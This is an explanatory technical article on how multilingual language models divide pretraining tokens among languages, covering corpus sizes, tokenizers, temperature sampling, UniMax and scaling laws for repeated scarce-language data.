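# How the Training Data of Multilingual Language Models Is Divided Among Languages

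## The allocation problem and the background it needs

The language mixture of a multilingual language model is the fraction of its training text that comes from each language. Developers who want one model to work in English, Hindi, Basque and a hundred other languages must choose the mixture before training begins, because the training budget is finite and every page of English takes the place of a page in another language. English text is abundant, but most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little text on the web. Equal shares would therefore train the model repeatedly on the same few pages of a language with little text, while shares proportional to the available text would leave most languages with almost no training text.

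### Pretraining, tokens and loss

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words that a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts out of the raw text. Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The model predicts one token after another through an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. In papers on the subject, N is the number of parameters, D is the total number of training tokens and K is the number of languages.

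Researchers usually measure a language model's success by its loss. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. Researchers compute it on held-out text, which is text they kept out of the training data, because a model can score well on pages it has memorised without predicting new ones any better. A multilingual model has one held-out loss per language, and these losses are difficult to compare with one another.

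*MrBERT* (2026), for example, describes a set of multilingual encoders (models that turn text into numerical representations for uses such as search) whose training mixture totals 6.1 trillion tokens. English gets 4.1 trillion tokens, or 67%. Spanish gets 8.6%, German 2.9%, and Occitan, a regional language of southern France, 0.003% (191 million tokens). Programming code and mathematics together take another 4% of the total, so the shares of the human languages add up to a little less than 100%.

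### How unevenly text is spread over languages

The large open corpora draw heavily on Common Crawl, an organisation that copies public web pages and gives the archives away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Corpus builders extract the text, run a classifier that labels each document with a language, remove duplicates and low-quality text, and publish the rest.

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest multilingual collections, with some 30 trillion tokens in close to 200 combinations of language and script. English accounts for 16 trillion, more than all the other languages together. Spanish has 658 billion, French 584 billion, Czech 126 billion and Basque 3.2 billion, so there is about 27 times as much English as French and 5,000 times as much English as Basque.

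Basque has a lot of text compared with many other languages. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) presents a corpus of 2.8 trillion tokens in 419 languages, in which the median language has 1.2 million tokens, or roughly ten novels. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which covers the release before HPLT 3.0, reports 71 billion words for Dutch but only 5.7 million for Pangasinan, a language of the Philippines, and 5.3 million for Northern Sotho, an official language of South Africa. It reports fewer than 400,000 for Nuer, a language of South Sudan and Ethiopia.

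*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) has the widest coverage, with 20 terabytes of text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. It excludes English, which has its own corpus, FineWeb. It spans 1,868 pairs of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 1,320 of the pairs, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects, so giving one of these languages a larger share of the training data mostly adds more text from those sources.

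Even these small numbers tend to be too high. When Kudugunta and colleagues inspected and filtered their corpus, the total fell from 5.0 trillion tokens to 2.8 trillion, a loss of less than half, while the median language fell from 7.1 million tokens to 1.2 million, a loss of five sixths. Much of the overcount comes from language classifier errors. If a rare language has a common relative, even a small error rate on the common language puts many wrong documents in the rare language's corpus. Penedo and colleagues report that these documents can make up more than 90% of a small corpus before filtering. Some remain in published releases. Annotators who checked a sample of the Bosnian part of HPLT 3.0 found that around 70% of its documents were in another language, mostly Serbian.

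English's share is uncertain too. Oepen and colleagues counted four open collections with the same tokenizer and found that English made up 78% of FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined, 55% of HPLT 3.0, 38% of MADLAD-400 and 35% of HPLT 2.0. Part of the spread probably comes from how thoroughly each team removed duplicates. HPLT 3.0 removes near-copies across the entire collection in most languages, but only within each crawl in English, Russian and Chinese, to save computation. An English page that appears in ten crawls can therefore be counted ten times, while a Finnish page would be counted once. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it could determine, but this figure counts sites regardless of how many pages they hold. When a developer adopts the natural distribution, in which each language's share of training equals its share of the corpus, the resulting mixture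 therefore depends heavily on which corpus they use.

Developers do not have to divide training data in proportion to the text available in each language. FineWeb2 has 1.51 terabytes of German and 1.32 terabytes of Spanish, but the MrBERT mixture has three times as much Spanish as German.

### Why a token is an uneven unit

The same content takes more tokens in some scripts than in others. A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from character sequences that are frequent in a sample of text. A common English word usually becomes one token, whereas a word in a script that was rare in the sample breaks into fragments, in the worst case into single bytes. The number of bytes also depends on the script, because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a Thai one.

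*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports token counts from six tokenizers on the same corpus of 101 languages. The tokenizers built from English alone split non-English text into more tokens, so one pass over the same corpus required more training tokens. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes another multilingual encoder, estimates the ratio of characters to tokens separately for each language instead of using a fixed English ratio, because the ratio varies widely between scripts.

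The measured size of a corpus also depends on the unit. Turkish and Thai take up almost the same disk space in FineWeb2, 285 and 279 gigabytes, but Turkish has 1.7 times as many words. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens by its makers' count and about 4.4 trillion by Oepen and colleagues' count. The two document counts are much closer, at 4.0 and 3.6 billion, which suggests that most of the gap in tokens comes from using different tokenizers.

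Equal shares of tokens in the mixture are therefore not equal shares of content. If a tokenizer uses 1.2 tokens per word in Spanish and 3 in Amharic, a billion tokens of each contain about 833 million Spanish words and 333 million Amharic words.

### From a share to a number of epochs

An epoch is one full pass over the available text of a language. Write p_i for the share of language i in the mixture, D_i for the tokens of that language in the training run, repeats included, and U_i for the distinct tokens that exist in the corpus. Then

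D_i = p_i · D, and the number of epochs is D_i / U_i.

Once the developer has chosen the length of the run, a language's share and the size of its corpus determine the number of epochs, or passes over the corpus. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, a language with a 1% share gets 10 billion tokens. If its corpus contains 2 billion tokens, that is 5 epochs. If a different tokenizer split the same corpus into 4 billion tokens, the same share would give 2.5 epochs.

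The table applies this arithmetic to the token counts in HPLT 3.0.

| Language | Distinct tokens available | Share of the whole corpus | Epochs at 1% of a 1-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 trillion | 55% | 0.0006 |
| Spanish | 658 billion | 2.3% | 0.015 |
| French | 584 billion | 2.0% | 0.017 |
| Czech | 126 billion | 0.43% | 0.08 |
| Finnish | 73 billion | 0.25% | 0.14 |
| Catalan | 22 billion | 0.08% | 0.45 |
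| Basque | 3.2 billion | 0.01% | 3.1 |

Under the natural distribution, the model trains on every language for the same number of epochs, about 0.03 here because the run uses a thirtieth of the corpus. No text repeats, and Basque gets about 110 million tokens. Raising Basque's share to 1% multiplies its tokens by about ninety, enough for three epochs of all the available Basque text. The median language of MADLAD-400 has only 1.2 million tokens. At 1% of the same run, those tokens would repeat more than 8,000 times, and a single epoch would make up roughly one millionth of the run. No plausible mixture gives such a language a visible share without extreme repetition, which is why most rules flatten the corpus shares only part of the way towards equality.

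### The problem stated formally

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, put the developer's choice as an optimisation problem. The model size N and the token budget D are given. Together they fix the cost, since training takes about 6 · N · D arithmetic operations. The unknown is the whole list of shares, p = (p_1, …, p_K). Let L_j(N, D, p) be the held-out loss in language j of a model trained with that list, and let w_j be an importance weight, the amount by which the developer cares about language j. The best mixture is the p that minimises

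w_1 · L_1(N, D, p) + w_2 · L_2(N, D, p) + … + w_K · L_K(N, D, p),

subject to p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K = 1, with no share below zero.

The developer has to choose the weights, and no experiment on losses can determine them. Cao and colleagues suggest estimating them from how much text people produce in each language, but a company with most of its customers in Thailand would choose different weights. The choice can change which allocation is best. Suppose that moving one percentage point of the budget from English to Swahili raises the English loss by 0.002 and lowers the Swahili loss by 0.05. With equal weights, the move is worth making. If English counts thirty times as much as Swahili, the weighted increase in English loss is 0.06, which is larger than the 0.05 decrease for Swahili, so the tokens should stay with English.

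The other difficulty is that each L_j depends on all of p, not just on p_j, because Portuguese text may change the loss in Spanish. If each loss depended only on its own language's share, a developer could draw K separate curves and trade them off. Instead, the developer has to search a space of mixtures with K − 1 dimensions, and finding the true losses for a single mixture requires training a model. Doing that repeatedly at full size is too expensive, so researchers train many small models, fit a formula that predicts the loss from N, D and p, and look for the mixture that minimizes the predicted loss.

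### The Chinchilla scaling law

A formula of this kind is a scaling law. The one from which most work on mixtures starts is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which takes its name from a model of theirs. It has no languages in it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the entropy of natural text, the error that would remain even for a model of unlimited size with unlimited data, because people do not write predictably. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, and it shrinks as the run gets longer. The constants A, B, α and β cannot be worked out in advance, so researchers estimate them, along with E, by training models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitting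 the curve.

The exponents set how quickly the returns diminish. With β equal to 0.3, for example, doubling the data reduces the data term to 81% of its previous value, and halving the term takes about ten times as many tokens. Extra tokens therefore lower the loss far more for a language that has had few of them than for one that has had trillions, which is the basic argument for giving small languages more than their natural share. Because the terms add, more data cannot make up indefinitely for a small model, and the loss approaches E + A/N^α as D grows.

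The law is hard to apply to one language in a mixture because it is unclear what D should mean. If D is the total number of tokens, the formula gives the same Swahili loss whether Swahili makes up 90% of the run or 0.1%, which cannot be right. If D counts only the Swahili tokens, the formula leaves out everything the model learns from other languages. Both definitions also give the fifth pass over a page the same weight as the first.

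### Transfer, interference and capacity

Cross-lingual transfer is an improvement in one language caused by training on another. For example, training on Spanish may lower a model's loss on Catalan, because the two languages share an alphabet, many words and much of their grammar.

Interference, the opposite of transfer, is a loss of quality in one language caused by training on another. A pair of languages can show transfer in one direction and interference in the other.

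A good mixture has to account for scarce data, transfer and limited capacity, which do not all call for the same shares. Scarcity limits a small language's share in practice, because after one epoch every further token is a repeat. Transfer can make up for a language's low share if the languages that help it most have high shares. It also gives a developer a reason to train on a language more than its own importance weight would justify. Capacity is limited because all K languages share the same N parameters. As more languages are added, each may get less capacity and results in the original languages may get worse, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

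## Sampling rules based on corpus size

Some rules for choosing a mixture use only the size of each language's corpus and, in one case, the length of the training run. They do not estimate transfer or capacity.

The two simplest rules are the natural distribution and equal shares. If three languages have corpora of 900 billion, 90 billion and 10 billion tokens, and the training run is 1 trillion tokens, the natural distribution gives them shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the model trains on each corpus exactly once. Equal shares give each language about 333 billion tokens, so the model trains on a little over a third of the largest corpus and repeats the smallest one about 33 times.

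### Temperature sampling

Temperature sampling covers the ground between these two. If q_i is the share of language i in the corpus, its share of the training tokens is

p_i = q_i^a / (q_1^a + q_2^a + … + q_K^a).

The developer picks the exponent a, usually between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the formula returns the natural distribution. At a = 0 every q_i^a equals 1, so all languages get the same share. Many papers give the temperature T = 1/a instead. An exponent of 0.3 is then a temperature of about 3.33, and a higher temperature means a more even mixture. Some papers, however, call the exponent itself the temperature.

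In the three-language example, raising 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 to the power 0.3 gives 0.969, 0.486 and 0.251. Dividing each by their sum, 1.706, gives shares of about 57%, 28% and 15%. The smallest language now gets 147 billion training tokens from a corpus of 10 billion, so the model trains on that corpus about 15 times.

The formula does not limit this repetition. A language's number of epochs is proportional to q_i^a / q_i, or q_i^(a−1), which keeps growing as the corpus gets smaller. With a = 0.3, a language with a thousandth as much text as another gets an eighth of the other's share, and the model goes through its corpus 126 times as often. Doubling the length of the training run doubles every language's number of epochs without changing the shares.

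### The exponents of multilingual BERT, XLM-R and mT5

Google's multilingual BERT, a 2018 encoder for 104 languages, used Wikipedia text and an exponent of 0.7. Later models used lower exponents, which made the mixture more even across languages. The exponent was 0.5 for XLM (2019) and 0.3 for both XLM-R and mT5.

XLM-R is Facebook's encoder for 100 languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues chose its exponent by training smaller models on Wikipedia with different exponents and testing them on XNLI. This benchmark covers 15 languages and tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Higher exponents raised the average score for English and French but lowered it for Swahili and Urdu. The researchers judged 0.3 best overall.

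They then used 0.3 on a different corpus, which they had built from one Common Crawl archive for English and twelve for every other language. That choice had already made the languages' shares of the corpus more even before they applied the exponent. The same value of a can therefore produce quite different mixtures in two projects, so exponents are hard to compare without knowing which corpora they were applied to.

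In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) examine this trade-off in Google's model for 101 languages. They trained a version with 1.2 billion parameters at three values of the exponent a, fine-tuned it on the XNLI task with only English examples, and tested it in English and the task's other languages. Average accuracy was 81.1% at a = 0.3 and 80.7% at both 0.2 and 0.7. Accuracy in individual languages changed much more than the average. Raising a from 0.3 to 0.7 increased accuracy in Russian from 81.5% to 82.8% but cut it in Swahili from 75.4% to 70.6%. Lowering a to 0.2 increased accuracy in Urdu by 0.4 points but reduced it in most other languages.

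A difference of 0.4 points in the average is small compared with the 2.0 points the same model lost without one of the filters that remove poor web pages. The average also depends on the benchmark, since XNLI weights 15 languages equally and leaves out more than eighty others in the training data, including nearly all of the smallest ones. The comparison supports 0.3 as a reasonable compromise for those 15 languages but provides little evidence beyond them.

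### The UniMax algorithm

Temperature sampling uses one exponent to set both the balance among large languages, such as English, Russian and Chinese, and the number of times the data for a small language, such as Yoruba, is repeated. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant et al., 2023) separates these two decisions. Its rule makes the mixture as even as possible without exceeding a fixed number of epochs, N, in any language. The rule's inputs are the corpus sizes, the total training budget and N.

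1. Sort the languages from the smallest corpus to the largest.
2. For the next language in the list, divide the remaining budget by the number of languages that have no allocation yet.
3. If this equal part comes to more than N epochs of the language's text, allocate N epochs. Otherwise allocate the equal part.
4. Subtract the allocation from the budget and return to step 2.
5. When every language has an allocation, divide each by their sum to get the shares.

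In the example, a cap of 4 epochs limits the language with the smallest corpus to 40 billion tokens, well below an equal share of the 1 trillion total (333 billion). An equal split of the remaining 960 billion would give the other two languages 480 billion each, but the middle language reaches its cap at 360 billion, so the largest gets the remaining 600 billion. The final shares are 60% for the largest, 36% for the middle and 4% for the smallest.

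The budget is divided starting with the smallest corpus, so whatever a small language cannot use goes to larger ones. Once one language can use its equal share, every later language can too, because the later corpora are at least as large. The large languages therefore all get the same number of tokens, and the small ones get only as many as the cap allows.

The table sets the rules side by side, with rounded shares and the number of epochs in brackets.

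| Rule | 900 billion tokens | 90 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution (a = 1) | 90% (1) | 9% (1) | 1% (1) |
| Temperature sampling, a = 0.7 | 80% (0.9) | 16% (1.8) | 3% (3.4) |
| Temperature sampling, a = 0.3 | 57% (0.6) | 28% (3.2) | 15% (15) |
| Equal shares (a = 0) | 33% (0.4) | 33% (3.7) | 33% (33) |
| UniMax, cap of 4 epochs | 60% (0.7) | 36% (4) | 4% (4) |

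UniMax shares depend on the length of the training run. With a budget of 100 billion tokens, no language in the example reaches the cap, so the three shares are equal. With 4 trillion tokens, all three languages reach it and the mixture matches the natural distribution again. The same shift appears in Chung and colleagues' corpus of 107 languages and script variants with a cap of one epoch. The 54 largest languages get 1.48% each in a short run, but in a run eight times as long, only the 21 largest stay below the cap, and they get 3.22% each.

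### What the UniMax experiments found

Chung and colleagues trained models of 1.2, 3.7 and 13 billion parameters with the mT5 architecture, on an eighth as many tokens as mT5's roughly 1 trillion. At each size they compared the natural distribution, temperature sampling with a = 0.3, and UniMax with a cap of one epoch. They built a separate tokenizer for each rule from text in that rule's proportions, so the comparison covers the vocabulary as well as the training mixture.

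The main test was TyDi QA, in which the model reads a passage and answers a question that a native speaker wrote. After further training on examples in all nine of the test's languages, the models scored as follows.

| Model size | Natural distribution | a = 0.3 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 80.1 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| 3.7 billion | 82.0 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| 13 billion | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

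These figures are averages of the nine scores that Chung and colleagues list for each model. Their paper has the same nine averages with rows and columns exchanged, which swaps 81.7 with 82.0, 82.2 with 83.3, and 83.9 with 84.0.

UniMax scored highest at every model size, but it beat temperature sampling by only about half a point, and changing the cap changed the score by as much. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, caps of 1, 5 and 10 epochs gave 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8, so UniMax with a cap of 5 was no better than temperature sampling. In a run four times as long, UniMax was 0.3 points ahead. It also led at all three sizes on a translation benchmark, across most language pairs. Both flatter rules beat the natural distribution by a larger margin, mostly because they did better on the smaller languages. At 13 billion parameters, Bengali scored 83.8 under the natural distribution, 86.6 with a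 = 0.3 and 89.5 under UniMax.

English made up 47.7% of the training tokens under the natural distribution and about 1% under UniMax, yet at 13 billion parameters its TyDi QA score fell only from 79.1 to 78.1. Chung and colleagues attribute this to transfer from the other languages. They may well be right, but TyDi QA is a weak test of this explanation because each question comes with the passage that contains the answer. A model could learn much less from English text and still find the answer in that passage.

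Held-out loss gives stronger evidence against a low exponent. The original mT5 corpus has 92,000 times as much English text as Yoruba. With an exponent of a = 0.3, English gets about 31 times Yoruba's share, so the model passes through the Yoruba text about 3,000 times as often as the English text. Over a trillion training tokens, the smallest corpora repeat more than 100 times.

Even in the short runs this caused overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. With a = 0.3, the held-out Yoruba loss showed no obvious overfitting at 1.2 billion parameters, a little at 3.7 billion, and clear overfitting at 13 billion. In a run four times as long, the smallest model overfitted too, after about 300,000 steps. UniMax showed no sign of overfitting. The comparisons behind XLM-R and mT5 used models of at most 1.2 billion parameters, so an exponent that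 looked safe in them could still cause overfitting in larger models. The next section covers how much a model learns from repeated tokens before it overfits.

### Results that favour the natural distribution

Flattening has done less well in later experiments. *Gamayun* is a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 12 languages, mainly Russian and English. Before the main training run, its developers compared the rules on Wikipedia text, training for nearly 50 billion tokens with each. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports the results as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is again better.

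| Rule | English | Russian | Bulgarian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 7.37 | 5.68 | 6.59 | 3.86 |
| Temperature sampling, a = 0.7 | 7.47 | 5.86 | 6.30 | 3.55 |
| Temperature sampling, a = 0.3 | 8.42 | 6.01 | 5.92 | 3.22 |
| UniMax, cap of 6 epochs | 8.68 | 6.14 | 6.68 | 3.87 |

The logarithms of these numbers give the change in loss. Lowering a from 1 to 0.7 raised the English loss by 0.013 and reduced the Telugu loss by 0.084, a net improvement under almost any weighting of the two languages. Lowering it further to 0.3 raised the English loss by another 0.120 and reduced the Telugu loss by another 0.098. If all seven languages in the comparison count equally, 0.7 is best. The developers cared most about English and Russian, so they kept the natural distribution (a = 1), a choice their results support only under those priorities.

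UniMax did worse than the natural distribution in six of the seven languages, and it did not improve results for Telugu. This is hard to reconcile with Chung and colleagues' results, but they used a cap of one epoch and measured question answering after further training, which may hide differences that are visible in perplexity.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) held English at 40% of 100 billion tokens and divided the rest among other languages using either the natural distribution or temperature sampling with a temperature of 3.3. With 400 other languages in the mixture, a 3-billion-parameter model had an English loss of 2.678 and averaged 49.6% on English benchmarks under the natural distribution, compared with 2.707 and 42.1% under temperature sampling. Both runs had the same number of English tokens, so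 the difference must come from the other 60%. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get more tokens under the natural distribution.

Transfer probably isn't the whole explanation. With only 25 other languages, the two English losses were almost identical (2.678 and 2.675), but the benchmark gap was already seven points.

### What corpus size leaves out

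A rule based only on corpus size gives similar shares to languages with similar amounts of text, whatever other languages are in the mixture. Galician has 8.8 billion characters in Chung and colleagues' updated corpus and Basque has 6.3 billion, so with a = 0.3 they get 0.64% and 0.58% of the tokens. But Galician is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, which each have hundreds of billions of characters or more, while Basque has no known living relatives. If transfer between languages works at all, Galician needs fewer tokens of its own than Basque to reach a given quality.

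Sampling rules based on corpus size also don't account for data quality. Chung and colleagues cite an audit which found that only 40% of the documents labelled Marathi in the mT5 corpus were well-formed Marathi, while half were in other languages. A low exponent raises the share of such a corpus in the training data, including its mislabelled and malformed text. Foroutan and colleagues blame this for part of the damage they saw from temperature sampling.

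Large corpora can also be low in quality. The Gamayun developers paired a fixed set of English text with growing amounts of Russian or Chinese from the mT5 corpus. Adding Russian kept lowering the Russian loss. Past a certain point, adding Chinese barely lowered the Chinese loss, while the English loss kept rising. The developers attribute the Chinese result partly to the quality of the text and partly to the language's distance from English.

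The rules also assume that an extra billion tokens helps a model equally in any two languages with equally large corpora. In the Chinchilla law, this means that B and β are the same for every language. Ignoring differences in these values may be the least harmful of the omissions. When Longpre and colleagues trained a separate model for each language, the curves of best achievable loss against computing power were nearly parallel in the six languages they compared, which suggests that extra data brings similar returns.

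These sampling rules also lack importance weights, and corpus size is a poor substitute for them. Chung and colleagues divided each language's share of mT5's training data by its share of the world's native speakers. The ratios ranged from one seventh to more than 900. Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi, which each have at least 50 million native speakers, had the lowest ratios, while European languages tended to have high ones.

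### Recent training runs that use these rules

Developers still use all of these rules, often with English handled separately. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on Google's open models, describes its language balancing only as "inspired by" UniMax. Longpre and colleagues used a UniMax mixture of 420 languages for training runs of 1 trillion tokens. Fifty languages, from German and Russian to Telugu and Afrikaans, each got 1.42% of the mixture, but English got 5%, a share that UniMax alone would not have produced.

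*Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) applies UniMax to the further training of existing models on a handful of languages, with a cap of 6 epochs and a budget of 850 billion characters. After a small manual adjustment, this gave 1 epoch for Swedish and Persian, about 1.8 for Finnish, 4.5 for Estonian and 6 for every other language.

Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) still used temperature sampling to train mmBERT, an encoder for more than 1,800 languages. They lowered the exponent from 0.7 to 0.5 and then 0.3 during training, partly to avoid more than five passes over the small corpora. They applied temperature sampling only to the text from FineWeb2 and set the amount of English directly.

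Equal shares remain common where every language has plenty of text. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose training text was half English and 6.25% each of eight other languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Indonesian. The training text totaled about 37 billion tokens, so each of the eight languages needed only 2.3 billion.

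## Making scarce text go further

Neither UniMax nor temperature sampling includes an estimate of how much a model learns from another pass over the same text. That amount determines how much of a training run can usefully be filled by a small corpus, such as the 3.2 billion tokens of Basque in HPLT 3.0. The measured benefit of a repeated pass is smaller than that of the first but greater than zero, and it depends on the size of the model, the length of the run and the other text in the mixture. Developers can also enlarge the corpus by adding translated or machine-written text or by filtering less strictly.

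### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models on English text, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. For up to about four epochs, repeating text gave almost the same loss as using new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

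To describe the decline after that, they replaced D in the Chinchilla law with effective data D′, the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − exp(−(D/U − 1)/R*))

Here D/U − 1 is the number of extra epochs, and R* is a constant they estimated at about 15. After a few epochs, D′ is still close to D. As the number of epochs increases, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches U · (1 + R*), or about 16 times the corpus. By this formula, the Basque corpus can never be worth more than about 51 billion fresh tokens, and the median corpus in MADLAD-400 no more than about 19 million, whatever share of the training data the developer gives them.

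In ATLAS, Longpre and colleagues use the same curve, with λ in place of 1/R*, and call it a saturation function:

S(D; U) = D, if D ≤ U

S(D; U) = U · [1 + (1 − exp(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ], if D > U

Longpre and colleagues fit all the constants at once, with a single λ for every language, because the older two-stage procedure needs measurements from both before and after the end of the first epoch. Those are hard to get for a small language. Swahili, for example, has 770 million tokens in MADLAD-400, but 1,000 training steps in their mid-sized models use about 1.05 billion tokens, so a Swahili model tested every 1,000 steps is already repeating text at its first test.

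If a corpus has U = 10 billion tokens and a model trains on D = 40 billion, there are three extra epochs. With λ = 0.5, a value chosen only for this example, exp(−1.5) is 0.223 and (1 − 0.223)/0.5 is 1.55, so S is 10 × (1 + 1.55), or about 25.5 billion effective tokens. The 30 billion repeated tokens have about the same effect as 15.5 billion fresh ones. The next table compares this λ with the 1/15 that Muennighoff and colleagues' estimate implies.

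| Epochs over 10 billion tokens | Effective tokens, λ = 0.5 | Effective tokens, λ = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 2 | 17.9 billion | 19.7 billion |
| 4 | 25.5 billion | 37.2 billion |
| 8 | 29.4 billion | 65.9 billion |
| 16 | 30.0 billion | 104.8 billion |
| No limit | 30 billion | 160 billion |

The two columns barely differ at two epochs but differ by more than a factor of two at eight, so the value of λ matters a lot for a small language. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text directly instead of estimating λ from a fitted law. They trained models for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to one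 half after roughly 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24 epochs, which is four to five epochs when the model trains on up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

In the saturation function, the average falls to one half at about 4 epochs if λ is 0.5 and at about 25 if λ is 1/15. Chai and Xiong's measurements are therefore much closer to the pessimistic column, at least for short runs. Chai and Xiong used a different optimizer and different text from Muennighoff and colleagues, which may explain some of the gap.

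The saturation function also can't account for overfitting, because S never falls as D grows and so the predicted loss never rises. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single epoch over the same text, and about a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss. They got a much better fit by adding a penalty that grows with (D/U − 1) · N/U. The penalty rises with N, so the best number of epochs over a fixed corpus should fall as models get larger. In their tests it fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. Chung and colleagues' Yoruba results, in which overfitting worsened with model size, fit this pattern.

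The order of the text also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong got a higher loss when they repeated one portion of the corpus several times before moving to the next than when they spread the same repeats over the whole training run.

### Repeating one language beside another

These experiments repeated the whole training set. In a multilingual run only the small corpora repeat, while the model keeps receiving fresh English.

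Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) reproduced that situation with German in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They cut the German in FineWeb2 down to pools of 50 million to 1 billion tokens, mixed each pool with an unlimited supply of English, and varied the German share in small steps. They did the same with French and Swahili pools of up to 500 million tokens. They trained models of 101 to 539 million parameters on about 100 tokens per parameter.

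When the pool of German text was small and its share of the training data was high, the German loss fell and then rose again. The number of epochs determined when the rise began, so a share that was safe with one pool could be harmful with a smaller one. The best number of epochs grew with the token budget and reached 15 to 20, far above the usual limit of four. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to the fresh English, which they say keeps the model from memorising the German.

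The best number of passes was lower for larger pools. In a related test with Wikipedia and scientific papers as the scarce text, it was about 30 for the smallest pools and below 7 for pools 25 times as large. At a given budget, larger models also did best with fewer passes because they memorise faster, but they still reached a lower German loss than small models.

For the pool of 50 million German tokens, the best German share was 9.5% in the smallest model and 1.9% in the largest. The largest model trained on five times as many tokens, so if both shares refer to full-length runs, the two models went through the German text a similar number of times, 19 and 20 epochs. A developer who found the best share with the small model and used it for the large one would repeat the German text about 100 times.

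English text helped only when German text was scarce. When Sedova and colleagues gave the models about 60 billion tokens of German, enough to avoid any repetition, a higher German share always lowered the German loss. Repetition also did not fully replace new text. At 539 million parameters, the best model with 50 million German tokens averaged 38.8% on seven German benchmarks, and the best with 1 billion averaged 42.6%.

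### The law for a scarce language in a mixture

Sedova and colleagues turned these results into a scaling law. Let p be the share of the scarce language and r = p · D/U its number of epochs, with r at least 1. Then

D_eff = (1 − p) · D + τ · U · [1 + r₁ · (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γ · p

L is the loss in the scarce language, and τ is the value of a fresh token of that language relative to an English token. The part of D_eff after τ is the same saturation function, with r₁ in place of 1/λ. The term γ · p is a penalty that grows with the share. The version for several model sizes adds a term C/N^β and replaces A with B · N^δ, so a shortage of data hurts large models more.

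Under the law, one more German token adds τ · exp(−(r − 1)/r₁) to the effective data but displaces an English token, which would have added 1. The effective data is largest when these two contributions are equal, at r = 1 + r₁ · ln τ. This value of r does not depend on the budget, the pool or the model, so only the γ term can make the optimum change with them. If γ is positive, as a penalty should be, the version of the law for several model sizes predicts that the best German share at a given budget rises with N, because a larger N gives the data term more weight relative to the penalty. In the experiments, that share fell as N grew.

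This may be one reason why the law works well at a known model size and poorly at a new one. When fitted to the first half of the training steps, it explained 95% of the variation in German loss in the second half, compared with 78% for a law that counts repeated tokens as fresh. Its estimate of the best German share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. When fitted to the smaller models and applied to the 539-million-parameter model, it explained 65% of the variation for German, 93% for French and 69% for Swahili. The German share it recommended for that model would have wasted 58% of the training tokens compared with the best share. Its recommended shares for French and Swahili fell outside the range that Sedova and colleagues had tried.

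The choice does not have to be exact, since a wide range of epoch counts gave almost the same loss in the tests with Wikipedia and scientific papers. Setting each scarce source's share separately with the two-source law also worked better than the best mixture with shares proportional to pool size. This suggests that a developer with many small languages may not need to test every combination of shares. However, those tests mixed kinds of English text and used only two scarce sources at a time.

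### How much Arabic the English replaces

*Mix, Don't Tune* (Jeha, Sedova and colleagues, 2026) compared training on a scarce language alone with training on it alongside English. The scarce language was Arabic, with its text again cut down from a large corpus. For training on Arabic alone, the table gives the number of epochs, up to a maximum of 100, at which the held-out loss was lowest.

| Distinct Arabic tokens | 150 million parameters | 380 million | 600 million | 1.43 billion |
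|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 100 | 79 | 55 | 24 |
| 50 million | 100 | 59 | 100 | 35 |
| 100 million | 95 | 34 | 28 | 12 |
| 200 million | 69 | 27 | 21 | 7 |
| 500 million | 60 | 20 | 14 | 8 |
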